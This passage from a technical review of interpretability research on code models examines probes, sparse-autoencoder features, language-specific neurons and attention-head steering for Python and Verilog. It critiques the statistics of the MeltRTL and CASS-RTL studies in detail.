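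Two features of the design could also explain part of the difference. Under the original meanings, `pickMarker` and `putMarker` change none of the three properties that the probes predict. In the fully reassigned version, both turn the robot, so even a probe working from a bare list would have more to track. The prompt also contains the final grids, which match the end of the program only under the original meanings, so activations that merely stored those grids would favour the original probe.

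The intervention changes the labels but not the model, so it cannot show that the model uses information about the state to choose the next instruction. It does strengthen the claim that the activations contain this information.

### Variable values in general code models

Small models can also learn to follow variables when trained to do so. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on programs that assign each variable either a number or another variable, with chains up to four assignments deep and irrelevant chains mixed in. The model first guessed numbers at random, then relied on a shortcut that favoured early assignments, and finally developed a mechanism that tracks the assignments across its layers.

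Evidence from general code models is weaker. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) ran solutions to Python problems from MBPP and HumanEval, logged the values of variables, and probed four code models for a variable's final value, with particular interest in cases where the model answers wrongly. Random guessing among the ten values in the vocabulary gives 10% accuracy, and the probe clearly beat that for three of the models. But a probe that has only learned which candidate values appear in the prompt could guess among those and be right about 31% of the time. None of the four probes reliably beat this stricter baseline.

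In a task where a text describes the contents of boxes and then how those contents change, probes recovered the original contents in 54% to 87% of cases and the current contents in at most 29%. The probes relied mostly on where a fact appeared in the text.

One of Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests gave a positive result. Six models had to track a variable's value through Python programs, and the answer did not appear in the prompt. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the right value far more often than chance. However, the right value was often the model's second choice, and the probe never did better than the model's own output scores. They acknowledge that some of their data and code are not yet public, so others cannot fully check these results.

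A model may also encode an answer in a form that its later layers cannot yet use. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, studied this with short Python programs whose answer is a single digit, mainly in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. At each layer they trained a linear probe for the answer. They also copied the activation at the end of the prompt into a second run, whose prompt contained the question but not the code, and ran the remaining layers. If the second run produced the right digit, the remaining layers could use the answer encoded in that activation.

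On average, the probe first succeeded 10.7 layers before both tests succeeded together, a gap of about 38% of the model's depth. Across 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42%. The gap can never be negative, because its endpoint requires both tests to succeed. A probe that gets many tries at one of ten digits will also sometimes succeed early by luck. Chen and colleagues report that their main findings held when they required success at two or three consecutive layers.

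Another experiment compared programs containing a `for` loop with programs that wrote out the same steps one by one. The answer became decodable at a similar depth in both, but the two forms diverged before the model could use it. Probes alone would not have revealed this difference. The experiment followed only the final answer through the layers and did not test whether the model represents each intermediate value as the program runs.

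### Features for correct and incorrect code

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for features that represent whether a model's code will work. They studied Gemma-2-2b, a general model with two billion parameters. The model wrote one answer to each of 1,000 MBPP problems, and an answer counted as correct if it passed all three of the problem's tests. They took activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and used ready-made SAEs to turn these into features at each of 26 layers.

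Tahimic and Cheng set aside half of the problems for choosing features. After removing features that are common in general text, they chose the best predictors of correct code by the statistic

$$t = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2/N_c + \sigma_w^2/N_w}},$$

where $c$ and $w$ stand for correct and wrong answers, $N$ is the number of answers, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's strength when it is active. Reversing the sign gives predictors of wrong code. For steering, they chose features by how much more often they were active before one kind of answer than before the other, whatever their strength.

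The highest-scoring predictors, chosen from more than 400,000 features, had $t$ values of 5.1 for correct code and 5.7 for wrong code. If the scores behaved like independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest would be around 4.6 even if no feature were related to correctness. The results on separate problems therefore matter more than these $t$ values.

In Gemma, the feature for wrong code had an F1 score of 0.821, almost the same as an alarm that always goes off. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of errors caught). Gemma passed only 29.9% of the problems, so a constant alarm would have a precision of about 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. Tahimic and Cheng call this feature a reliable error alarm and treat the one for correct code as a failure, though the latter's F1 of 0.504 is slightly above the 0.46 from calling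 everything correct. The AUC is a better measure because it does not depend on how common errors are. It is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Both features had an AUC of about 0.6.

Steering gave causal evidence that the direction for correct code affects the model's answers. Adding it during generation fixed 4.04% of the wrong answers but broke 14.66% of the right ones. In one repaired case, a function meant to count characters had returned zero for all of them, and the steered version counted them correctly. At Gemma's pass rate, steering 1,000 problems would fix about 28 answers and break about 44. Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the error alarm goes off, but an alarm that goes off nearly every time would protect few correct answers.

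They also changed the model's weights so that no layer could write in the direction for correct code. This broke 83.6% of previously correct answers, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. The broken answers were often comments or empty strings, so the model evidently needs this direction to produce code at all. That is a weaker finding than showing that the direction helps the model get code right. Steering with the direction for wrong code mostly made the model repeat the digit 8.

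*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) also examines the last token of the prompt, but with a linear probe. A successful prediction may reflect how hard or familiar the problem is. It cannot come from checking the program, because the model has not written one yet.

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) followed models as they edited real software. They collected 22,714 runs on 1,231 tasks with two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, and tested the program after each edit. On unseen tasks, linear probes achieved an AUC of up to 0.83 in predicting whether the current version passed its tests. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50.

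The control with shuffled labels rules out memorisation, but the probe could still be detecting an answer already present in the conversation. These agents run tests and see the results, so the activations may reflect a failure message instead of an analysis of the code. Silva and colleagues also report above-chance predictions up to about 25 steps ahead. But a label stays the same until the next edit, and the median run had only two edits in 52 steps, so predicting a distant outcome may often require little more than recognising the current one.

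### Neurons for one language, layers for many

A file's programming language is easier to test for than its correctness, because the researcher already knows which language each file uses. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, searched CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for neurons (individual units in the MLPs) that are active mainly for one of 11 languages. They had trouble isolating neurons for Java and C#, which closely resemble several other languages. They also applied a model's final output step to its middle layers while it translated code between languages. When CodeLlama was about to write Rust's range syntax, two dots, its middle layers decoded to words such as `range` and `until`, which come from English and from other programming languages.

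Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, first tried the same way of finding neurons, which considers only how often each one is active. Removing the supposed Python neurons from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its Python score from 46.3% to 42.8%, but its JavaScript score fell much further, from 40.9% to 26.0%. They replaced the method with a score that also estimates whether a neuron affects the output. For neuron $n$ and language $L$, it is

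$$\mathrm{PLS}(n,L) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in D_L}\left[\,|a_n(s)| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(s)}{\partial a_n(s)}\right|\,\right],$$

the average, over code samples $s$ in that language, of the neuron's activation times the sensitivity of the prediction error $\mathcal{L}$ to it. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score there is at least 1.5 times its score in any other language and among the highest overall. Yin and colleagues then set each language's neurons to zero and measured pass@3 on problems in five languages. As a control, they removed equally many random neurons.

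| Language | Llama: intact | Own neurons removed | Random removed | Qwen: intact | Own neurons removed | Random removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C++ | 47.6% | 6.7% | 31.1% | 79.3% | 40.2% | 73.2% |
| Java | 49.4% | 27.4% | 51.2% | 76.8% | 40.2% | 72.0% |
| Python | 46.3% | 7.9% | 37.8% | 76.8% | 43.9% | 54.9% |
| Go | 34.8% | 4.3% | 32.9% | 71.3% | 4.3% | 58.0% |
| JavaScript | 40.9% | 23.2% | 40.2% | 98.2% | 79.9% | 94.5% |

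In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removing a language's own neurons always hurt performance in that language more than removing random ones. The effect was clearest for Go. Removing its 315 neurons in Llama, about 0.02% of the total, nearly eliminated correct Go code but left Java's score unchanged and lowered Python's by less than two points.

Other sets of neurons were less specific to one language. Removing Llama's Python neurons cut its JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%, although removing Qwen's lowered its score only from 98.2% to 97.0%. Removing the C++ neurons lowered the Java score by about 18 points in both models. Some of the random removals also did substantial damage. One in Llama lowered the JavaScript score to 25.0%, below the 31.1% after removing the same number of C++ neurons. A few random sets therefore give an unreliable estimate of the damage that any removal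 would do.

Yin and colleagues also looked for layers that represent what code does regardless of programming language. They renamed the variables in a function, or took the same function in another language, and compared the average activations of the two versions. Similarity was high in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and 31 to 43 of Qwen, which they call concept layers. A linear probe for each token's grammatical role did worst within these layers.

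High similarity between matching functions means little if unrelated functions also look alike. A more informative test used activations from these layers to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing. This gave an F1 score of 0.823 in Llama, compared with 0.684 from asking the model directly, and about 0.86 in Qwen, compared with 0.768. The layers evidently help to identify matching programs, but two programs can match because they address the same kind of problem, without the model having worked out what either returns.

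### The same sum in symbols, words and Python

Arithmetic allows a closer comparison, because the same calculation can be written in very different ways. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. The models' accuracy depended a good deal on the form. Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% of the multiplications in Python, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words.

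Naganna and colleagues searched for the neurons responsible by replacing a neuron's activation with its value from a problem with other numbers and measuring the effect on the probability of the right answer. They first used a gradient estimate to narrow the candidates to 2,000 per layer. They ran the search separately for each form, at the last token and from layer 16 upwards, and kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three forms. When they replaced all other neurons in those layers with average values, the model kept almost all of its performance on addition and subtraction. The attention heads and the earlier layers stayed intact, so the shared neurons were sufficient only for the last part of the computation.

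Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one form but failed in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, copying about the top 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of the failures. For multiplication, the method repaired 80% to 85%. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none. They conclude that the model uses one arithmetic circuit for all three forms and fails when the circuit is in the wrong state.

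However, the copied activations may have contained the answer itself. The copied neurons run from layer 16 to the last layer, and a linear probe could already read the result at layer 19 in more than half of cases. The experiment is good evidence that the three forms share the stage that turns a result into an output token, but weaker evidence about whether they share the calculation before that.

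The neurons' functions overlap but are not identical. Earlier research had found that such neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range or an operand with a certain remainder. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B responded to exactly the same types of pattern in all three forms. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication.

### Which results should carry over to hardware descriptions?

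The findings about language identity probably apply to Verilog too. Verilog has words such as `posedge` and `endmodule` that set it apart from common software languages, and a researcher could repeat Yin and colleagues' experiment with a collection of Verilog files and a benchmark that has test benches. Neither neuron study isolates neurons for an HDL. The results for Java and C++ suggest that some Verilog neurons would also be used for C, which shares many of its operators, and the result for Go suggests that the set of Verilog neurons could be very small. Removing these neurons would show what the model needs to write Verilog, but not whether it represents the circuit, since a model that can no longer write `posedge` will fail every sequential design.

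The search for concept layers would partly carry over to Verilog. Renaming the signals in a module doesn't change the circuit, just as renaming variables doesn't change what a program does. Comparing across languages is harder, because Verilog specifies how work is divided among clock cycles and a C function does not. A C function that multiplies two matrices could correspond to a circuit that finishes in one cycle or one that takes a thousand.

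Arithmetic neurons may matter less for hardware code than one would expect, because a model can write `assign s = a + b;` without adding anything. It does have to add when it predicts an output for particular inputs, for example when writing the expected values in a test bench, and hardware addition follows different rules from Python's. If `a`, `b` and `s` are eight bits wide, 200 plus 100 gives 44, because the result wraps around at 256. Neurons that produce 300 in Python would produce the wrong answer here unless something else in the model applied the width.

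The problem with the error alarm applies equally to Verilog. RTLCoder passed 34% of the problems on the newer version of VerilogEval, so an alarm that flagged every answer as wrong would have an F1 of about 0.80. Any feature or probe for faulty Verilog has to beat that figure.

Findings about execution state are the least likely to carry over to Verilog, because its statements don't each produce one new state, as Karel's instructions do. Even for Python, where the text largely follows the order of execution, there is only weak evidence that general code models represent intermediate values.

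The method of changing a program's meaning while keeping its text may be more useful for Verilog than the original probes. A researcher could give a model starting values and many blocks like the register swap `a <= b; b <= a;`, where hardware and software rules produce different final values. The researcher would record the model's activations once, then train one set of probes to predict the hardware values and another to predict the software values. Higher accuracy on the software values would also be informative, because most HDL models learned from far more software than Verilog.

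## Do attention heads show whether generated Verilog is correct?

In two studies, a group at the University of Central Florida searched a model's attention heads for signs that a Verilog design is correct, then used those heads to steer the model towards working designs. The group mainly studied Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a general code model with 1,920 heads (40 in each of 48 layers).

The studies build on inference-time intervention (ITI), which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models answer questions more truthfully. In ITI, researchers record every attention head's output on true and false answers, train a probe on each head to tell the two apart, and select the heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, they add a small vector to each selected head's output. The vector points from the head's average output on false answers towards its average output on true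 ones. For Verilog, the studies used working and faulty circuits instead of true and false answers.

### How MeltRTL selects and steers heads

In *MeltRTL*, Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues (2026) collected 200 Verilog modules from GitHub, OpenCores (a library of open hardware designs) and similar sources, and paired each with a written instruction. They removed modules that did not parse and used simulation and formal checks to sort the rest into correct and faulty. A faulty module might have a wrong state transition or a signal with the wrong starting value. They also divided the modules into combinational logic, sequential logic that handles data, and finite-state machines (FSMs).

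They ran the instructions and modules through the model, recorded each head's output, and trained three kinds of probe to predict correctness: a linear probe, a small MLP, and a support vector classifier with a radial basis function kernel (RBF-SVC). The RBF-SVC compares a new activation with stored examples and gives the nearest ones the most weight, so it can draw a curved boundary between the classes.

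During generation, they change the residual stream after each layer's attention step from $\tilde x^{\ell+1}$ to

$$x^{\ell+1} = \tilde x^{\ell+1} + \alpha \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sigma_h^{\ell}\,\theta_h^{\ell}.$$

The switch $\sigma_h^\ell$ is 1 for selected heads and 0 for all others. The vector $\theta_h^\ell$ has length 1 and should point towards correct designs, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it is applied. Each "expert" in the paper is a set of heads chosen using modules of one class, and the "multi-expert" version uses the heads for all three classes together.

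Mashnoor and colleagues give no formula for $\theta_h^\ell$. For a linear probe, the obvious choice is the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. An RBF-SVC has no single such direction, because the shortest way across a curved boundary depends on where the activation starts. Their best result uses the RBF-SVC, so it is unclear how much of what the probe learned went into the steering.

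### More working designs, and more code that tools accept

They tested the method on VerilogEval. The reported percentages fit 150 problems, six fewer than the benchmark contains.

| Version | Can be synthesized | Functionally correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsteered | 85.3% | 45.3% |
| One set of heads | 93.3% | 52.0% |
| Heads for all three classes | 96.0% | 60.0% |

The multi-expert version solved 90 problems, compared with 68 for the unsteered model. It also wrote 144 designs that a synthesis tool could translate into gates, up from 128. Some of the new passes may come from better-formed code rather than better circuits. Assuming every correct design could be synthesized, about 53% of the synthesizable designs were correct before steering. At that rate, the 16 additional synthesizable designs would include 8 or 9 correct ones, more than a third of the 22-problem gain.

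The results by class are the most interesting for interpretability because they could show that different heads matter for different kinds of circuit. Mashnoor and colleagues do not state how many problems each class contains, but counts of 75, 42 and 33 add up to 150 and reproduce the unsteered percentages exactly.

| Class | Implied problems | Unsteered | Heads chosen without regard to class | Heads for this class | Heads for all three classes |
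|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Combinational | 75 | 68.0% | 70.7% | 72.7% | 79.8% |
| Sequential | 42 | 31.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 43.6% |
| FSM | 33 | 12.1% | 6.1% | 15.3% | 21.7% |

The share of FSM problems solved correctly nearly doubled, from 12.1% to 21.7%, but with 33 problems this is a rise from four to about seven. The evidence that heads specialise is even weaker. On sequential problems, the heads chosen for that class did no better than heads chosen without regard to class. On FSM problems, the FSM heads scored 15.3% and the sequential heads scored 15.2%, which is five problems each. On combinational problems, the combinational heads beat the sequential heads by about one problem.

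The class results also disagree with the overall results. The last column averages about 57% when weighted by the number of problems, three points below the reported 60%. No single set of heads, whether chosen for one class or without regard to class, averages more than about 48%, but the overall score for a single set is 52%. Mashnoor and colleagues do not explain these differences.

### The best of 297 settings

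The score of 60.00% is the highest from 297 reported experiments, in which Mashnoor and colleagues varied the type of probe, the number of heads from 5 to 48, and the strength from 0.1 to 5.0. (The values they list would give 330 experiments.) The best setting used an RBF-SVC with 15 heads and a strength of 3.0.

A search of this size finds high scores even when no setting works. Suppose that steering has no effect and that each run solves 45.3% of the problems on average. With 150 problems, the standard error of a score is

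$$\sqrt{\frac{0.453 \times 0.547}{150}} \approx 0.041,$$

or about four percentage points. The largest of 297 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean on average. The best of 297 useless settings would therefore score about 57%.

This is a rough upper bound on the noise from selection. All the settings are tested on the same problems, and scores vary less by chance if the model almost always passes the easy ones and fails the hard ones. Neighbouring settings probably also produce similar answers, so the search contains fewer than 297 independent attempts.

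The actual score is 60%, three points above 57%. Under the same assumptions, about 6% of searches among useless settings would reach 60%, which suggests that some of the gain is real. But the baseline is also uncertain, because it was measured on a limited number of problems. If the unsteered model's true rate were 48%, which is well within the error, nearly half of such searches would reach 60%. The reported p-value of 0.015 doesn't resolve this, because it matches a test of one steered version against the baseline, with no correction for the other settings.

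Other scores in the search also look noisy. A linear probe with 48 heads and a strength of 0.1 reached 59.33%, one problem fewer than the best setting. The vectors it added had a combined length of at most 4.8, compared with 45 for the best setting, and Mashnoor and colleagues describe strengths below 1 as too weak for meaningful gains. The worst setting scored 33.67%, and the noise calculation gives about 34% for the worst of 297 settings with no effect. Strong steering probably caused some of the low scores, but chance alone could produce a range close to the observed 34% to 60%.

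The result for synthesis is more convincing. By the same calculation, the best of 297 settings that had no effect would reach about 94%, while the best settings in the search reached 99.3%, or 149 of the 150 designs. Steering very probably helps this model write code that hardware tools accept.

Choosing the setting on half of the problems and scoring it on the other half would separate real gains in correctness from gains due to chance. Mashnoor and colleagues describe no such split, even in the version they published at the DATE 2026 conference, which has the same numbers. Repeating the whole search with random heads and random vectors would be another useful control. If the best random setting also came close to 60%, the probes would have contributed nothing.

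### Heads that move with the probe

If a few heads carry information about correctness, different methods should find roughly the same ones. In MeltRTL, however, the location of the selected heads depends strongly on the type of probe.

| Probe | Selected heads in layers 32–40 | Selected heads in layers 42–46 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| RBF-SVC | 11.6% | 88.4% |
| MLP | 53.6% | 46.4% |

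These figures are for heads chosen without regard to class. Mashnoor and colleagues state that 73.7% to 94.7% of the selected heads are in the late layers across probes and classes, but this range holds only for the linear and RBF-SVC probes. With the MLP probe, the share is 35.1% to 46.4%.

They suggest that MLPs can pick up signals in earlier layers that simpler probes miss. That is possible, and Jin and Rinard's MLP probes on the Karel robot also found more than their linear probe. But an RBF-SVC is also non-linear, and the heads it ranks highest are mostly in the late layers. Alternatively, many heads may be about equally informative, so that small random differences in training decide which ones rank highest.

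Each attention head in this model outputs 128 numbers. With only 200 modules, a linear probe on those numbers can almost always separate the modules labeled correct from those labeled faulty, even if the labels are random. Only the probe's accuracy on unseen modules is therefore informative. Mashnoor and colleagues don't report this accuracy. They compare the probes by how well the steered model scores.

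The probes also don't control for differences in the text. The 200 modules describe different circuits, so correct and faulty modules may differ in length, style or type. If FSMs were more often faulty than adders, a head that distinguishes FSMs from adders would appear to detect faults. In the heads that the RBF-SVC selected, the norm of the activation vector was mostly between 15 and 25 for correct designs and between 5 and 15 for faulty ones. This difference could reflect something as simple as module size, and the researcher would have to rule that out before treating the norm as a sign of correctness.

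### CASS-RTL and a better control for wording

*CASS-RTL* (Akyash, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of wording with two kinds of comparison for each task. One compares a correct design with a faulty design for the same instruction. The other compares two correct designs that are written differently but behave identically.

The register `reg8` from earlier has two correct designs, the `if` statement and the one-line version with question marks. A version that checks `enable` before `reset` is faulty. A head that responds only to wording should respond both to the difference between the two correct designs and to the difference between a correct design and the faulty one. A head that is sensitive to the fault should respond more strongly to the second difference.

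They measure a head's response by its attention weights at the end-of-text token, which follows the finished design. These weights add up to 1, so they can be treated as a probability distribution over the earlier tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $Q$ departs from a distribution $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P_t \ln\frac{P_t}{Q_t}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical. The score of a head is the divergence between the correct and the faulty design minus the divergence between the two correct designs,

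$$S = D(P_{\text{correct}}\,\|\,P_{\text{faulty}}) - D(P_{\text{correct A}}\,\|\,P_{\text{correct B}}),$$

averaged over all tasks. The 30 heads with the highest scores go on to the steering stage.

This is a better control than anything in MeltRTL, where every difference between correct and faulty modules can contribute to a probe's accuracy. Subtracting the second divergence removes the part of the response that a harmless rewrite also causes, but it removes the right amount only if the wording differs about equally in both comparisons. In the `reg8` example, the harmless rewrite changes most of the block, while the fault only swaps two conditions. The subtraction would then hide heads that respond to the fault. If faulty designs usually differed in wording from correct ones more than correct ones differ from each other, the score would again favor heads that respond to wording. Akyash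 and colleagues do not report matching the pairs by how much text changed.

A more basic problem is that the divergence compares two distributions position by position, but the designs have different lengths. Suppose a head gives 10%, 80% and 10% of its attention to three tokens. In a second text, an extra token at the front receives 5%, and the same three tokens receive 5%, 80% and 10%. The head still concentrates on the same token, but that token is now third. Comparing the two texts position by position gives a divergence of 2.08. Removing the extra token and rescaling the rest reduces it to 0.02. Akyash and colleagues do not describe how they aligned the texts. Without proper alignment, an added line near the top of a module could affect a head's score far more than a wrong operator.

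Work on ordinary software shows that closely matched pairs of correct and faulty programs may not be enough to find a general sign of correctness. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) made faulty Python programs by applying one small edit to a correct one, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and kept the edits that made the tests fail. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python tasks that use external libraries, a direction found from these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind with high accuracy, but it did not carry over to choosing the correct program among candidate answers to the benchmark's tasks.

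### A subspace that leaves out the difference it needs

For each design, Akyash and colleagues join the outputs of the 30 selected heads at the end-of-text token into one vector $X$. With 128 numbers per head, it has 3,840 entries. They compute the average vector of the correct designs, $\mu^+$, and of the faulty ones, $\mu^-$. They subtract $\mu^+$ from every correct vector and $\mu^-$ from every faulty one, pool the results, and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. The leading directions form the columns of a matrix $B$. At each token the model writes, they change the current vector to

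$$X_{\text{steered}} = X + \alpha\,BB^\top(\mu^+ - X).$$

The matrix $BB^\top$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the chosen subspace. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.3$, this part moves 30% of the way towards the average correct design.

Subtracting each class's own average before PCA removes the difference between the averages. Suppose each design had only two numbers. The first reflects module length and ranges from −10 to 10 in both classes. The second is 1 for every correct design and −1 for every faulty one, so it identifies correctness perfectly. After the subtraction, the second number is 0 for every design, so PCA finds only length. Steering then moves every design towards an average length and leaves the second number unchanged.

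In real activations, the difference between the averages may lie partly along the directions that PCA finds. It probably does in Akyash and colleagues' data, because correct and faulty designs form visibly separate groups in their plot of the first two directions. The procedure doesn't guarantee this, though, and the separation could still come from length or style. In their work on software, Ribeiro and colleagues explain that PCA keeps the largest source of variation, so it loses correctness if length or formatting varies more. The difference between class averages keeps correctness, but mixes it with everything else that differs between the classes. In their experiments, the difference between averages gave better results on both benchmarks.

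A second plot uses linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two labelled groups. Correct and faulty designs overlap little in the plot, and Akyash and colleagues conclude that correctness is linearly decodable. But in 3,840 dimensions, some direction will nearly always separate a few hundred designs perfectly, even if the labels are random. They do not state how many designs they used or whether the plotted designs were held out from the fitting. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would be a quick check.

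The CASS-RTL paper's comparison of methods lists the label requirement of CASS-RTL as "None" and that of ITI as "Truth". CASS-RTL avoids training a classifier, but it still needs labels of which designs are correct to score the heads and compute the averages. A simulator can provide these labels without a human, and ITI for Verilog can use the same ones.

The formula also doesn't explain why steering works. It uses the average activation for correct designs, $\mu^+$, but not the average for faulty ones, $\mu^-$, so steering may help by pulling unusual activations towards typical ones. Replacing $\mu^+$ with $\mu^-$ would test this. If the model then wrote equally good Verilog, it would not matter that the average came from correct designs. The averages are also taken at the end of finished designs, whereas steering acts on every token from the first line on, so steering may partly push activations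 towards whatever the heads represent at the end of a module.

### What steering changes

Akyash and colleagues tested CASS-RTL on three models and compared it with their own version of ITI. For ITI, they also used 30 heads, chosen by how accurate a separate classifier was on each. They then added the difference between the average activations for correct and faulty code.

| Model and benchmark | pass@1: unsteered | ITI | CASS-RTL | pass@10: unsteered | ITI | CASS-RTL |
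|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeLlama 7B, VerilogEval | 18.2% | 24.3% | 28.8% | 24.3% | 27.5% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, VerilogEval | 37.1% | 44.8% | 48.7% | 50.6% | 51.2% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, CVDP | 10.2% | 12.8% | 16.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 20.5% |
| CodeV, CVDP | 5.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 10.2% |

For Qwen on VerilogEval, the pass@1 scores correspond to 58 of 156 problems solved without steering, 70 with ITI and 76 with CASS-RTL. ITI therefore accounts for 12 of the 18 additional solutions, and CASS-RTL leads it by six. A standard paired test of that lead would give a p-value of 0.03 if CASS-RTL solved six problems that ITI failed and lost none, but 0.07 if it gained seven and lost one. The gain over the unsteered model is more robust, since it would remain statistically significant even if steering had fixed 40 answers and broken 22.

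The CVDP scores are consistent with a test set of 78 problems, about a tenth of that benchmark. On that count, Qwen's rise from 10.2% to 16.6% means it solved 13 problems instead of 8. But CASS-RTL beats the unsteered model in every row of the table, and a lucky result on one model would not explain that.

Selection is a smaller problem here than in MeltRTL. Akyash and colleagues tried five numbers of heads between 5 and 40 on VerilogEval itself, and pass@1 was highest with 30, the number they use. By the same reasoning as before, if none of the five settings had any real effect, the best would gain at most about 4.5 points by luck, much less than the 11.6 they report. They do not say how they chose the strength of 0.3, or whether they tuned ITI as carefully.

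Unsteered Qwen solves 50.6% of VerilogEval within ten attempts, slightly more than CASS-RTL solves with one. Most of the gain in pass@1 could therefore come from making the model more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally. ITI's results fit this explanation well, because it adds 12 solved problems at one attempt but only one at ten. CASS-RTL still adds nine at ten attempts, so it may also help the model solve a few new problems.

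### Switching the heads off

Ablation provides the most direct causal evidence in either study that the highest-scoring heads matter for writing Verilog that works. Akyash and colleagues masked the outputs of these heads during generation and, as a control, masked the same number of randomly chosen heads. Functional correctness fell sharply without the highest-scoring heads and only slightly without the random ones.

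It is less clear that the attention heads matter for correctness in particular, because a working design also needs heads that help to match `begin` with `end` or copy signal names from the port list. In an extreme case from software, Tahimic and Cheng blocked a direction for correct code, which left Gemma writing comments and empty strings. To show that the heads deal with circuit behaviour, a researcher would have to find that the ablated model still writes valid Verilog with the right ports but makes more mistakes about resets, timing or state transitions. Ablation should also harm the model's Python less than its Verilog, unless the heads represent correctness in all code.

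The control would also be fairer if the random heads came from the same layers as the selected heads and had outputs of similar size. Random heads come from anywhere in the network, while the selected ones may be concentrated in a few layers or have unusually large outputs. Several random sets would be better than one, since Yin and colleagues found that the effects of removing random neurons ranged from harmless to severe.

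Akyash and colleagues also argue from the model's logits, the scores it turns into probabilities, for the tokens of a reference solution. The average logit of these tokens rises with the strength of steering, and they take this to mean that the model becomes more confident in the correct code. But a token's probability also depends on the logits of the other possible tokens. If the correct token has a logit of 2 and the only alternative has 1, the correct token has a probability of 73%. If steering raises those logits to 3 and 4, its probability drops to 27%. They report only the logits of the correct tokens, so the probabilities could have moved either way.

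Steering models both toward and away from correct code would give stronger evidence that the steering affects correctness specifically. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* reports such a test for Python, in smaller models from the same Qwen family. Adding a correctness direction raised pass@1 by up to 15.6% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 11.0% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Subtracting it lowered pass@1 by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively. This combination of gains and losses is harder to explain as a general disturbance to the model than losses alone would be. Neither Verilog study reports the effect of steering away from correct designs.

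### Two baselines for one model

The unsteered Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scores 45.3% on VerilogEval in MeltRTL and 37.1% in CASS-RTL. The six problems missing from MeltRTL cannot explain the gap, because excluding them from CASS-RTL would raise the score there to only 38.7%, even if the model had failed all six. The studies may have used different prompts, sampling settings, or releases of the model or benchmark, but neither gives enough detail to tell which.

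The eight-point gap is more than half of MeltRTL's reported gain, so changing the prompt might achieve much of what steering does. The gap also makes the two methods hard to rank. CASS-RTL's steered score of 48.7% is only three points above MeltRTL's unsteered score. Akyash and colleagues cite MeltRTL, whose four authors all worked on CASS-RTL too, but they compare their method only with ITI. Running both methods from the same baseline would show whether the more careful choice of heads is an improvement.

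A correctness signal can be just as sensitive to the data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested 576 combinations of model, prompt, method and data set on software. They counted a direction as successful if it picked the one correct program out of four, so chance is 25%. On BigCodeBench, the best method was right in 71% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, when it had learned from other tasks in the same benchmark, but in only 16% to 28% when it had learned from tasks written by a language model. The Verilog studies also fit probes or directions on one collection of designs and apply them to another, but they never measure whether these can still tell correct designs from faulty ones in the second collection.

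### Do models know when their Verilog is wrong?

Akyash and colleagues draw on research on natural language to interpret their results. They argue that "models often know when they generate wrong RTL" but fail to use this knowledge. They cite a classifier that told true statements from false ones with 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on which language model's activations it used. On this view, the selected heads encode that a circuit is faulty, and steering makes the model use that information.

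The evidence supports a weaker claim, that some heads' activity correlates with correctness and that these heads affect how often the model's Verilog passes its tests. A head could do both without detecting errors. For example, it might respond to how familiar a design is, since a model is more likely to get a common counter right than an unusual protocol. It might also carry information that every good design needs, such as port names.

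Either part of the claim can also be true without the other. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that mechanistic methods could not correct a model's errors despite near-perfect internal representations, so decodable information may be of no use for repair. Steering can also improve a model's output without using any internal representation of correctness, as a clearer prompt can.

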